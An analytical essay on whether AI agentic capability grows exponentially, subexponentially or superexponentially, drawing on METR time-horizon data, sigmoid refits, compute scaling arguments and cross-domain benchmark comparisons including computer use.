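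| Released | Time horizon | Index: doublings above the first model | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 23% |
| Year 1 | 1 hour | 2 | 50% |
| Year 2 | 4 hours | 4 | 77% |
| Year 3 | 16 hours | 6 | 92% |

The horizon grows exponentially, doubling every six months. The index rises linearly, by two units a year. The success rate gains 27 points, then 27, then 15, and seems to be slowing. Linear growth is subexponential because its doubling time keeps lengthening. The index, for example, takes one year to go from 2 to 4 and two years to go from 4 to 8. "Agency scales subexponentially" would therefore be true if measured by the index but false if measured by the horizon, even for the same models. Adding 100 to every value of the index would be legitimate, but it would change all of the index's doubling times.

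Real models behave much like the invented ones. Nguyen and Fithian gave each AI an ability score that didn't use human task times, then looked for the best way to match these scores to METR's horizons. A straight-line relationship between the scores and the logarithm of the horizon fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). So the same progress can appear as exponential growth in horizons and linear growth in ability.

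Critics of the ECI object to its S-shaped curve, which by assumption treats a rise from 27 to 50 per cent as equal to a rise from 50 to 73 per cent. Other curves may fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. If each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the data would determine only the order of the models. The critics also point out that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. Benchmarks published since 2024 separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, on average, which might account for part of the ECI's acceleration that year.

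The time horizon looks safer, because hours have a true zero and four hours is twice two. But it is hard to convert hours into ability. Cotra's figures put the horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If ability were proportional to hours, that one update would have been a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5, which few people believe.

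The critics suggest that the horizon grows exponentially because the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. A doctoral student might finish in an afternoon a problem that would take a capable beginner months of study, yet we wouldn't normally call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. If human time does rise this way, steady progress in the difficulty of the tasks AI can do will produce exponential growth in the horizon.

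This argument seems sound for "capability in general", but many questions don't require such a broad measure. Someone who wants to know when an AI will complete month-long software projects can use the horizon as it stands, because the question is about hours of human work. Employers also pay for work by the hour, so hours arguably measure economic value, though only loosely. Chess ratings similarly avoid most of the problem because they measure the chance of winning, and winning is what most people mean by being good at chess.

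### Which comparisons survive

Stretching a test's scale, even unevenly, doesn't change the order of the models. If one model beats another on a reliable test of some skill, it is probably better at that skill, but the scores don't show by how much.

Doubling times can also be compared across domains, as long as they come from the same measure. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's human data to define a different horizon, the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than the human testers. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50 per cent horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Both figures can be correct, but someone who used the first measure for one domain and the second for another could find a gap in progress that came entirely from the definitions.

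Even METR's own formula gives different rates when the human times come from a different source. For models released in 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on their suite and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug-fixing tasks. The human times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates of how long each fix would take someone who already knows the code. Kwa and colleagues suspect these estimates are too low for the easier tasks compared with contractors' times, which would widen the range of task lengths and make the horizon appear to grow faster.

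Claims that progress is accelerating depend on each unit of the scale representing the same amount of progress. In November 2026, METR estimated that progress on AECI, a benchmark measure used by Anthropic, had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Stretching the upper part of the scale relative to the lower part would change that ratio, though moving the zero or changing the unit size throughout would not. Any claim that agency is slowing down depends on the scale in the same way.

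A slowdown is also hard to detect in time-horizon data. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves fit past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Of the three meanings of "slower", being behind is therefore the easiest to establish and losing speed is the hardest.

### Two reanalyses of METR's data

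METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on the 228 tasks and 26 AIs in METR's public data. They replaced log t in the formula with a curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others, fitted its shape to the data, and used the same curve for every AI.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for the AIs than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

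Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the flexible curve was a real improvement by fitting it to about four-fifths of the task families and predicting the AIs' results on the rest. They repeated this until every family had been left out once. On all 12 scores they used, both versions of their method predicted better than a variant of METR's formula with one shared slope, though for most individual AIs the difference was small enough to be noise. The gains were concentrated among AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest AIs, the choice of curve made almost no difference.

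So models may have crossed the range from 2 to 30 minutes with less improvement than the chart suggests. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that the curve could be flat or steep again for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the current data. If it is steep there, horizon growth will slow even if models keep improving as before, and people could easily mistake the slowdown for a limit on agency.

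The other reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examines the human times. METR's analysis treats each task's time as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or an estimate, and leaves out people who tried a task and failed. When ErnestScribbler recalculated the results to account for these problems, doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version.

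The horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent, presumably because the people who failed would have needed longer. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as the typical spread between people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For o3, which has a horizon of 121 minutes on the newer suite, the range would be from about 53 minutes to more than four and a half hours.

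It makes sense that the doubling time holds up better, because if every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the ratios between models stay the same. Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of their trend more than any single horizon for a related reason, which is that a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises the estimates for all models together.

An error that grows with task length would not cancel out this way. METR may have had its stronger testers attempt the harder tasks, in which case the times for long tasks are too short relative to the rest. Suppose half-hour tasks have the right times but tasks listed at eight hours would take a typical tester sixteen. A model family that seemed to go from 30 minutes to eight hours (four doublings) would really have reached sixteen hours (five doublings), so its true doubling time would be 20 per cent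 shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data on who attempted which task, and has asked METR for it.

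## Slow exponential growth and subexponential growth

Growth is exponential if its doubling time stays constant, whether that is four months or forty years. Only then does a single doubling time describe the whole trend. Growth is subexponential if each doubling takes longer than the last and the lengthening never stops, and superexponential if each doubling takes less time. The formulas below give one example of each, where H is a quantity with a true zero, such as the time horizon, t is calendar time, and the other letters are constants.

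Exponential: H = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Subexponential (linear): H = H₀ + b × t

Superexponential (hyperbolic): H = A / (T − t)

In the exponential formula, every doubling takes the same time, D. In the linear one, the next doubling takes H/b, which gets longer as H rises. In the hyperbolic one, H doubles whenever the time left before T halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and H would be infinite at T.

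The table follows three invented time horizons for five years. Each starts at one hour.

| Year | Doubles every 4 months | Doubles every 20 months | Gains 5 hours a year | Time the linear series needs for its next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2.4 months |
| 1 | 8 | 1.5 | 6 | 14.4 months |
| 2 | 64 | 2.3 | 11 | 26.4 months |
| 3 | 512 | 3.5 | 16 | 38.4 months |
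| 4 | 4,096 | 5.3 | 21 | 50.4 months |
| 5 | 32,768 | 8 | 26 | 62.4 months |

The 20-month series ends up thousands of times behind the 4-month one, but it is also exponential, growing by 52 per cent every year. The linear series is the only subexponential one of the three, because its growth falls from 500 per cent in the first year to 24 per cent in the fifth. It is still well ahead of the 20-month series throughout the table, and stays ahead until the tenth year, so the slowest series in the table is not the subexponential one.

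The two exponential columns are close to real cases. METR estimates a doubling time of roughly 20 months for Tesla's driving software and a little over four months for recent models on software tasks. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, both would be straight lines, with Tesla's much shallower. Only a line that bends downwards would be evidence of subexponential growth.

### Three readings of the claim

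The claim that "agency scales subexponentially" is ambiguous about what agency scales with. One reading is that the doubling time of agentic ability keeps getting longer over calendar time. Charts of time horizons against release dates can test this directly, because they need no information about compute.

A second reading is that agency grows more slowly than any power of compute. If ability follows a power law, C^k, each doubling of compute multiplies it by the same factor, 2^k, which may be as small as 1.01. On the second reading, this factor falls toward 1 as compute grows, so a doubling eventually brings almost no proportional gain. Ability that rises with the logarithm of compute is one example. If agency scaled this way and other abilities did not, the difference would be real, and developers could not remove it by continuing to increase compute at the present rate.

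The weakest reading of the claim that agency scales subexponentially is that agency grows more slowly than an exponential function of compute, such as e^C. Suppose that going from one unit of compute to two doubled the horizon. If growth were exponential, each further unit would double it again, so 11 units would give 1,024 times the original horizon and 101 units about 10^30 times. Training compute for leading language models has risen 10,000-fold since 2020, and no ability in any known domain has grown exponentially with compute in this way. The weakest reading is therefore true of agency, but it is equally true of chess, exam questions and text prediction.

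The second reading implies the first as long as compute grows no faster than exponentially. The first doesn't imply the second, because the doubling time could also lengthen if developers added compute more slowly. Readers can easily draw a conclusion about calendar time from evidence that supports only the weakest reading.

That mistake is especially tempting because scores often rise by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by ten, as Ruan and colleagues found for model families. People summarise this as needing exponentially more compute for linear gains, but those gains are in a score with an arbitrary unit. If the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the score, as it roughly does in METR's data, then the horizon grows as a power of compute.

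### From compute to calendar time

Suppose that the horizon is a power of compute, and that compute doubles every d months:

H = a × C^k

C = C₀ × 2^(t/d)

Substituting the second formula into the first gives

H = a × C₀^k × 2^(kt/d)

The horizon doubles every d/k months, because that is how long kt/d takes to rise by 1. The earlier examples with exponents of 0.5 and 0.25 follow this general rule. As long as compute grows exponentially, the horizon does too, and k changes only the doubling time.

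The formula can also be used to find k from a horizon's doubling time. If d is 5.5 months, which is within Epoch AI's range for language models, a 4-month doubling implies k = 5.5/4 = 1.375 and a 20-month doubling implies k = 5.5/20 = 0.275. With Epoch AI's central figure of 5.2 months, the exponents are 1.3 and 0.26. At d = 5.5, ten times as much compute would multiply the first horizon by about 24 and the second by 1.9. Despite this large difference, neither horizon grows subexponentially in time or more slowly than every power of compute.

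These exponents assume that both domains receive the same growth in compute, which may well be false. If the compute behind a driving system had doubled only every 27.5 months, its exponent would be 27.5/20, or 1.375. Driving would then gain as much from each doubling of compute as software does, and the whole difference in speed would come from how fast developers added compute.

The calculation also assumes that all the progress came from compute. If better training methods supplied half of the doublings in each domain, both exponents would be half as large. *METR Time Horizons*, a post that responds to METR's January 2026 update, notes that compute and software horizons had both historically grown by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, which implies an exponent of about 1. In 2024 and 2025 horizons grew about tenfold a year, while compute costs rose no faster than before. With compute still growing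 by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, the implied exponent is between 1.7 and 2.1. The post attributes the change mainly to developers scaling up reinforcement learning. Since the exponent for software can double within a couple of years, it is not a fixed property of agency, and a low exponent for driving might not be fixed either.

For growth to be subexponential while compute keeps doubling on schedule, the relation between ability and compute has to be weaker than a power law. Take a horizon that rises with the logarithm of compute:

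H = a + b × log₂ C

Since log₂ C rises by 1 every d months, this becomes

H = (a + b × log₂ C₀) + (b/d) × t

which is linear growth. If b were two hours, the horizon would gain two hours every 5.5 months indefinitely, and each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. This is what the second reading would look like on a chart.

### A sigmoid through METR's data

METR's time-horizon series is the best place to look for such a bend in an agentic domain. METR estimates each model's horizon without using the model's release date, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method doesn't assume the exponential trend.

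Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dispute the finding. They took METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling:

H = γ × σ(δ₁t + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling, and the two δ's determine how steep the curve is and when it rises. The curve's estimated inflection point, where it begins to flatten, is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

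A curve of this form reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR originally estimated horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The fit therefore implies that horizons would level off at roughly 200 minutes.

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a plateau. They treat a model's horizon as the product of two technologies:

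H = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R)

B is the ability of the base model, and R is the ability added by training in step-by-step reasoning, which is zero for models without that training. In their preferred version, B and R are both sigmoid functions of the release date. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, gains in base ability were slowing when reasoning training arrived and kept the overall trend going.

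Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised model in which several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together. Before the first inflection, every factor is growing, so the product grows exponentially. The growth rate drops each time a factor levels off, and the product flattens when the last one does. A succession of S-curves can therefore look like a single exponential. However, the theorem assumes a fixed number of factors, and if researchers keep finding new ones, the plateau will keep moving later. They accept that their forecast depends on whether there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

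Their evidence that sigmoids fit better is each curve's mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and estimated horizons. The square root of this error is easier to interpret because it is in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
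| Base and reasoning, flexible curves | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid easily has the lowest squared error, but the comparison is tilted in its favour. Ge and colleagues chose its constants to minimise this error, whereas METR's exponential minimises error in the logarithm of the horizon. The choice matters a lot because the horizons range from seconds to hours. Missing a 173-minute horizon by a tenth adds about 300 to the sum of squares, while overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon tenfold adds less than 0.1. The squared error is therefore, in effect, a measure of how closely a curve fits the last few models.

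The bottom row has the same problem. A product of two exponentials can reproduce METR's single exponential if γ₂ is set to nearly zero, so it should fit at least as well. Its error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success rates on individual tasks instead. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair and that they tested every curve only on the data used to fit it. The gap between 5 and 18 minutes is also small compared with the uncertainty in the horizons. METR's original interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

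METR's general answer to proposals of this kind is that the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Well below the ceiling, doubling γ and moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves the curve almost unchanged. For example, if one sigmoid has a ceiling of 1,000 hours and another has a ceiling of 2,000 hours and an inflection one doubling time later, they differ by half of one per cent when both have reached about ten hours. No task suite could detect that difference. Kwa and colleagues had only 12 leading models, and an exponential already fitted them very well (R² of at least 0.96). They decided that curves with more parameters would probably overfit, and that the data could not be used to determine whether or when a plateau would come.

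This answer would not be enough if the inflection point had passed, because a curve's ceiling can be estimated from data beyond its inflection. Ge and colleagues' claim that it had passed was therefore testable, and it soon failed. METR had published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, but the paper's data series ended one model before it. That estimate alone wouldn't have settled the matter, since its interval extended down to about 110 minutes. METR then estimated 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6.

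Part of that jump comes from METR's change of task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent. Raising the implied ceiling by the same percentage takes it from 200 minutes to about 310, still less than half of the figure for Opus 4.6. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts just above this raised ceiling, at 5.3 hours (318 minutes). METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested how much the estimate depends on analytical choices. Other reasonable curves for success against task length lowered it by up to 35 per cent, and leaving out publicly available tasks lowered it to 7 hours and 11 minutes. All of these lower estimates are still well above the raised ceiling.

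The longer record is also evidence against a single sigmoid. A sigmoid's proportional growth rate, δ₁ × (1 − H/γ), can only fall, so its doubling time should lengthen from the start. METR's fits give shorter doubling times for later start dates: 196 days since 2019 (95 per cent interval 162 to 223), 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161) and 89 days since 2024. A chart by Poleg based on METR's results, which includes models up to April 2026, still shows a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023.

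The model with two sigmoids is harder to dismiss because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and only then levels off, so earlier results can't do much to distinguish the two. But both forecasts were too low for the start of that year. Cotra notes that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours at the end of 2026. That trend would have reached 12 hours around the summer, but Opus 4.6 reached it in February.

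Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) uses the episode to argue that people tend to claim a trend is bending at whatever moment they happen to be studying it. It compares the sigmoid fit to official forecasts of solar power, which repeatedly showed growth levelling off when it didn't. It also gives airspeed records as an example of a trend that did level off. They rose through several generations of engines, each with its own S-curve, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. This is the pattern Ge and colleagues have in mind for AI.

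The essay recommends that someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend assume it will last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, the trend would last another seven years, with a 22 per cent chance of lasting less than two. The estimate is quite sensitive to the starting date, though. The faster pace that began in 2024 had lasted little more than two years, so by the same rule it would be expected to last only about two more.

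Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right that a good fit to the past doesn't rule out a plateau. The version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference has a much firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still says that the inflection point has passed, but the measurements from the first months of 2026 contradict that.

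### The case for superexponential growth

Several researchers expect that if METR's trend departs from an exponential, it will bend upwards. Kwa and colleagues argue from the definition of an AI's horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. An AI that could match skilled people on tasks of any length would have no such task length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such an AI, the trend must at some point have been faster than exponential.

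A reader of a blog by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours superexponential trends, objects that any real system is finite. Its horizon might go from 10 years to 100 and then 1,000, but it would still be finite. The disagreement depends largely on the standard of success. A system with even a tiny chance of an irreparable mistake each day has less than a 50 per cent chance of completing a long enough task. But people make irreparable mistakes too, so a system could outperform them at every task length and still have a finite horizon by METR's definition. This may be why *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds more support for a superexponential curve when it measures horizons relative to human reliability than when it uses METR's measure. The argument doesn't establish when growth would speed up. The trend could remain exponential for decades and bend upwards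 only at the end.

Evidence that the bend has already begun is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to four measures of progress and compared how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says that 50 per cent horizons are already well into superexponential growth on easy-to-check software engineering tasks. On such tasks, an AI can write its own tests and revise its work until it passes them, so it can recover from most of its mistakes.

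A trend can accelerate without being superexponential. If the doubling time fell once, from seven months to about four, and then stayed there, the trend would be one exponential followed by a faster one. *METR Time Horizons* expects the doubling time to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute and can't keep growing so fast. Someone looking only at data from 2024 onwards would then see the doubling time lengthen and might conclude that growth was subexponential, even though the trend had returned to its old exponential rate.

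The four curves that Moss fitted to METR's data can't settle the question either. They model ability over time as a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic, a power of time, and a curve that levels off. The power curve could have shown either subexponential or superexponential growth, and it showed superexponential growth, so this analysis doesn't support subexponential growth. But the curve that levels off fitted about as well as the others.

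On average, the straight line reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. The quadratic reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029. The saturating curve almost never reaches either. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date, but the data barely changed the initial assumption about that date. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's original paper, replied that most of these alternatives would fit badly if they also had to cover the years since 2019. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power of time would fit best.

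### How many observations it takes

The AI Futures Project's forecasting model expresses all three forms with one number, which it labels as how much easier or harder each doubling gets. Call it r. If the first doubling takes D₁, the next takes r × D₁, the one after that r² × D₁, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

D₁ × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

If each doubling takes r times as long as the one before, growth is exponential when r = 1, subexponential when r > 1 and superexponential when r < 1. With r = 0.9 and a first doubling that takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

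Small changes in r shift forecasts by many years. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that changing r from 0.92 to 1, with everything else at the model's default settings, delays the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. METR warns that there is little data on r, and that varying it can put the first fully automated AI programmer anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

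There is so little data because the curves stay close together at first. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. After a year, there have been 3 doublings if r = 1, 2.8 if r = 1.1 and 3.4 if r = 0.9. METR's error bars have typically been a factor of two in each direction, or one doubling, so all three would look the same. After two years the figures are 6, 4.9 and 8.7. By then the superexponential curve stands out, but the subexponential one is still only about one doubling behind the exponential.

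Distinguishing r = 1.1 from r = 1 would take roughly 140 models over two years, 40 over three years or 20 over four. This estimate comes from fitting a parabola to the logarithm of the horizon over time and requiring its curvature to be at least twice its standard error. It assumes that the models are evenly spaced and have independent errors of the size METR describes. Waiting helps more than testing more models, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of models but with the square of the length of the record. METR's public data cover 26 models. Some of METR's errors affect all models alike and would cancel, which lowers the number of models needed, but some models are also actually better or worse than the trend, which raises it.

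Subexponential growth is much harder to detect in slow domains. If the first doubling takes 20 months instead of four, the same curve is stretched fivefold in time, so five years of data show only as much of the bend as one year would have shown. Detecting r = 1.1 would then take about 1,400 measurements of METR's usual precision. We can therefore tell from a few years of driving data that progress is slow, but it would take much longer to tell whether it is subexponential, unless the measurements are far more precise than METR's.

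## Measured rates in knowledge, reasoning and computer tasks

Until the middle of 2025, the only long record of time horizons covered software and research work, so nobody could use it to compare how models perform as agents with how they perform on exams. That July, METR published the first systematic comparison across domains. It used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some record or estimate of how long the tasks take people, and it ran almost no new tests.

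Several of these tests require little or no agency. GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice science questions that are difficult even for people with doctorates in the subject. MATH and the mock AIME exams contain contest problems, and LiveCodeBench has programming puzzles, mostly from websites where programmers practise for contests and job interviews. WebArena and OSWorld are agentic. In WebArena, an agent carries out tasks on websites and can read the text and structure behind each page. In OSWorld, it sees screenshots and has to click and type like a person. METR compared all these tests with its own suite of agentic software tasks, and also looked at video questions and Tesla's driving software.

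### From published scores to time horizons

For some benchmarks, METR had scores on individual tasks or on groups of tasks, such as LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard puzzles, so it could fit both the horizon h and the slope β of its S-shaped curve. METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the models tested on it had slopes below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, compared with 1.82 at a slope of 0.6, the average on METR's own suite.

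Multiple-choice tests needed a correction for lucky guesses. The usual form is

p = c + (1 − c) × σ(β(log h − log t))

where c is the chance of guessing correctly. With four options, c is one quarter. A model facing a question exactly as long as its horizon works out the answer half the time and guesses correctly on a quarter of the remaining occasions, so it scores 62.5 per cent.

Most leaderboards publish only one overall percentage per model, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope. In those cases METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. This works well for scores near 50 per cent but badly for very high or very low ones. On a benchmark with equal numbers of tasks that take people 2, 8 and 32 minutes, a model that scores 50 per cent has a horizon of 8 minutes whatever the slope. A model that scores 90 per cent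 has a horizon of about two and a half hours if the slope is 0.6, but just under an hour if it is 1.2. If the true slope were 1.2, assuming 0.6 would give more than four doublings between the two models instead of fewer than three.

METR checked for this kind of error by applying the rough method to benchmarks where it also had detailed data. On its own suite, the rough horizons were always within a factor of two of the originals and usually within 25 per cent. On LiveCodeBench, where the real slope is much steeper than 0.6, the rough method exaggerated the lead of OpenAI's o4-mini model. It also showed faster growth than the detailed data did on the science questions and the AIME, though missing scores for early 2024 probably caused part of the AIME difference. All three errors made progress look too fast, so the rates in domains without detailed data, including computer use, may also be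 too high.

Some of the human times were measured, and others were educated guesses. For GPQA Diamond, METR averaged the times given by two experts for each question. Thomas Kwa, who worked on the study, supplied some of the other times himself. For LiveCodeBench, he used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard puzzles, roughly how long such problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. For MATH, he built a small app and answered questions until he had four examples at each of five difficulty levels. He got 24 out of 28 right.

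METR also lengthened the times for tasks that people often fail. In effect, it divided the time by the human success rate, so a ten-minute task that half of people fail counts as twenty minutes. That is the average total time if people tried one after another until someone succeeded. The adjustment is small for the first question of a mock AIME, where METR assumed a success rate of 98 per cent, but it multiplies the time for the last question by ten. METR didn't adjust the times in its own software suite, because many testers had failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as not trying. That may make the software horizons look a little short compared with the others.

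### Results by domain

METR reported most of its results as ranges for groups of domains.

| Domain | Benchmark | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Contest mathematics | MATH, mock AIME | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months (mock AIME about 3) |
| Programming puzzles | LiveCodeBench | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
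| Agentic software and research tasks | METR's own suite | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter, so roughly 1 to 3 minutes | Similar to the domains above |
| Video questions | Video-MME | Not meaningful, because longer videos are barely harder | Not meaningful |

The rate of improvement on agentic software tasks is in the middle of the group, alongside the rates for science questions and contest mathematics. The software tasks require a model to write code, run it and respond to the results for an hour or more, so their rate should have been noticeably lower if agency were a separate and slower ability. Only Tesla's driving software clearly had a lower rate.

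Contest mathematics improved somewhat faster than agentic software. A preliminary version of *Cross-domain time horizon* estimated that mathematics horizons rose about fiftyfold in a year, doubling roughly every two months. After METR obtained results for individual questions and adjusted for human success rates, mathematics looked more like the other domains. Horizons that double every three months grow sixteenfold in a year, compared with eightfold for those that double every four months.

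METR found no domain in which progress was clearly subexponential. It also concluded that growth was exponential or superexponential in every domain it examined, but the first statement is safer. The LiveCodeBench record, for example, covers little more than a year because it begins with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in a family that Anthropic released in March 2024. At METR's usual precision, a year of data can't distinguish a constant doubling time from one that lengthens by a tenth with each doubling. The measured growth rate is probably also too high because the record starts with a small model, and METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would have done much better.

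The choice of domains is a bigger weakness. Researchers tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress, and AI systems are relatively good at nearly all the domains METR could include. The most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the benchmarks leave out most of the skills these jobs require. METR had hardly any domains with short horizons, so it couldn't say whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate. The study is good evidence that AI is improving as fast at some agentic work as it is on exams, but it can't establish that this is true of all agentic work.

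### Computer use: far behind, but not slower

In March 2025 the best models' horizons for computer use were about fifty times shorter than in the other domains, which METR described as a lag of about two years. The two figures agree because a fiftyfold increase takes between five and six doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling.

With round starting figures of 100 minutes for software and 2 minutes for computer use, doubling every four months would bring them to 6,400 and 128 minutes after two years. Software would still be fifty times ahead and computer use still about two years behind, although the difference would have grown from 98 minutes to more than 6,000. If computer use doubled every six months instead, it would reach only 32 minutes, and its lag would grow from under two years to about two and a half. A lower rate therefore makes the lag grow over time, but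 the size of the lag at any one date gives no information about the rate.

Separate figures support METR's estimate of the time horizon for computer tasks. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people completed about 73 per cent of OSWorld tasks, taking a median of about 112 seconds, when the best AI systems scored a little over 40 per cent. Dividing 112 seconds by the human success rate gives a typical task length of about two and a half minutes. With METR's assumed slope, a score of 40 per cent implies a horizon of a little over a minute and a half, about one-sixtieth of the 100 minutes for software. The horizon's growth rate is less certain because estimating it also requires converting earlier, much lower scores, and the assumed slope affects those conversions more.

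Researchers disagreed about why computer use was so far behind. *Cross-domain time horizon* suggested that models were good at absorbing a lot of information but bad at acting coherently, and that most work requires the kind of agency OSWorld tests. If so, the fifty-fold gap would measure how weak AI agency was. A reader replied that the problem was probably poor vision and clumsy mouse use instead.

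The OSWorld paper examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75 per cent of them. The agents often wrote detailed, correct plans, then clicked in the wrong place. This suggests that poor mouse control contributed to the failures, though a failed attempt can contain both a bad click and a bad decision. METR pointed out that clicking might not explain the similarly poor results on WebArena, where an agent can read the contents of the page directly. The most likely explanation is a mixture of causes, with perception and control accounting for a large part of the gap on OSWorld. A general inability to act coherently can't have been the main problem, because agents also had time horizons of about 100 minutes on software tasks, which need coherent action but no mouse.

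METR's rates roughly implied that the horizon for computer use would double five more times in the 20 months after March 2025, reaching about an hour in November 2026. A model with that horizon should complete well over 90 per cent of tasks as short as those in the original OSWorld.

The newest results come from OSWorld 2.0, a different version of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent, compared with 65.7 per cent for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations of completion time, Astra needed roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol roughly 75. People needed about two minutes for a typical task in the original version, so either the new tasks are much longer or the agents work very slowly.

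Whether the prediction held depends on which of these is true. On METR's usual slope, a model that completes 72.6 per cent of tasks has a horizon about three times the typical task length. The one-hour prediction is correct if OSWorld 2.0 tasks typically take a person about 20 minutes, in which case Astra is half as fast as a person. If the tasks take people only four minutes, the horizon is about 12 minutes and progress fell well short of METR's rate. METR finds that on software tasks agents are typically several times faster than people when they succeed, which favours the 20-minute figure, but working from screenshots may be much slower than writing code.

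Even 12 minutes would be about seven times the 2025 level, or nearly three doublings in twenty months. The lag would have grown, but computer use would still have improved. OpenAI reports that Astra, with updated software around it, completes browser tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as Sol did. Greater speed makes an agent more useful, but it doesn't show whether the agent can handle longer tasks.

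### Agentic software tasks up to November 2026

METR's software series is the longest record of progress in any agentic domain, and it now extends well beyond the 2025 comparison. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted the horizons measured by then much better than a straight line, the simplest form of subexponential growth.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. He had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might produce eight-hour horizons by that August. It didn't, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

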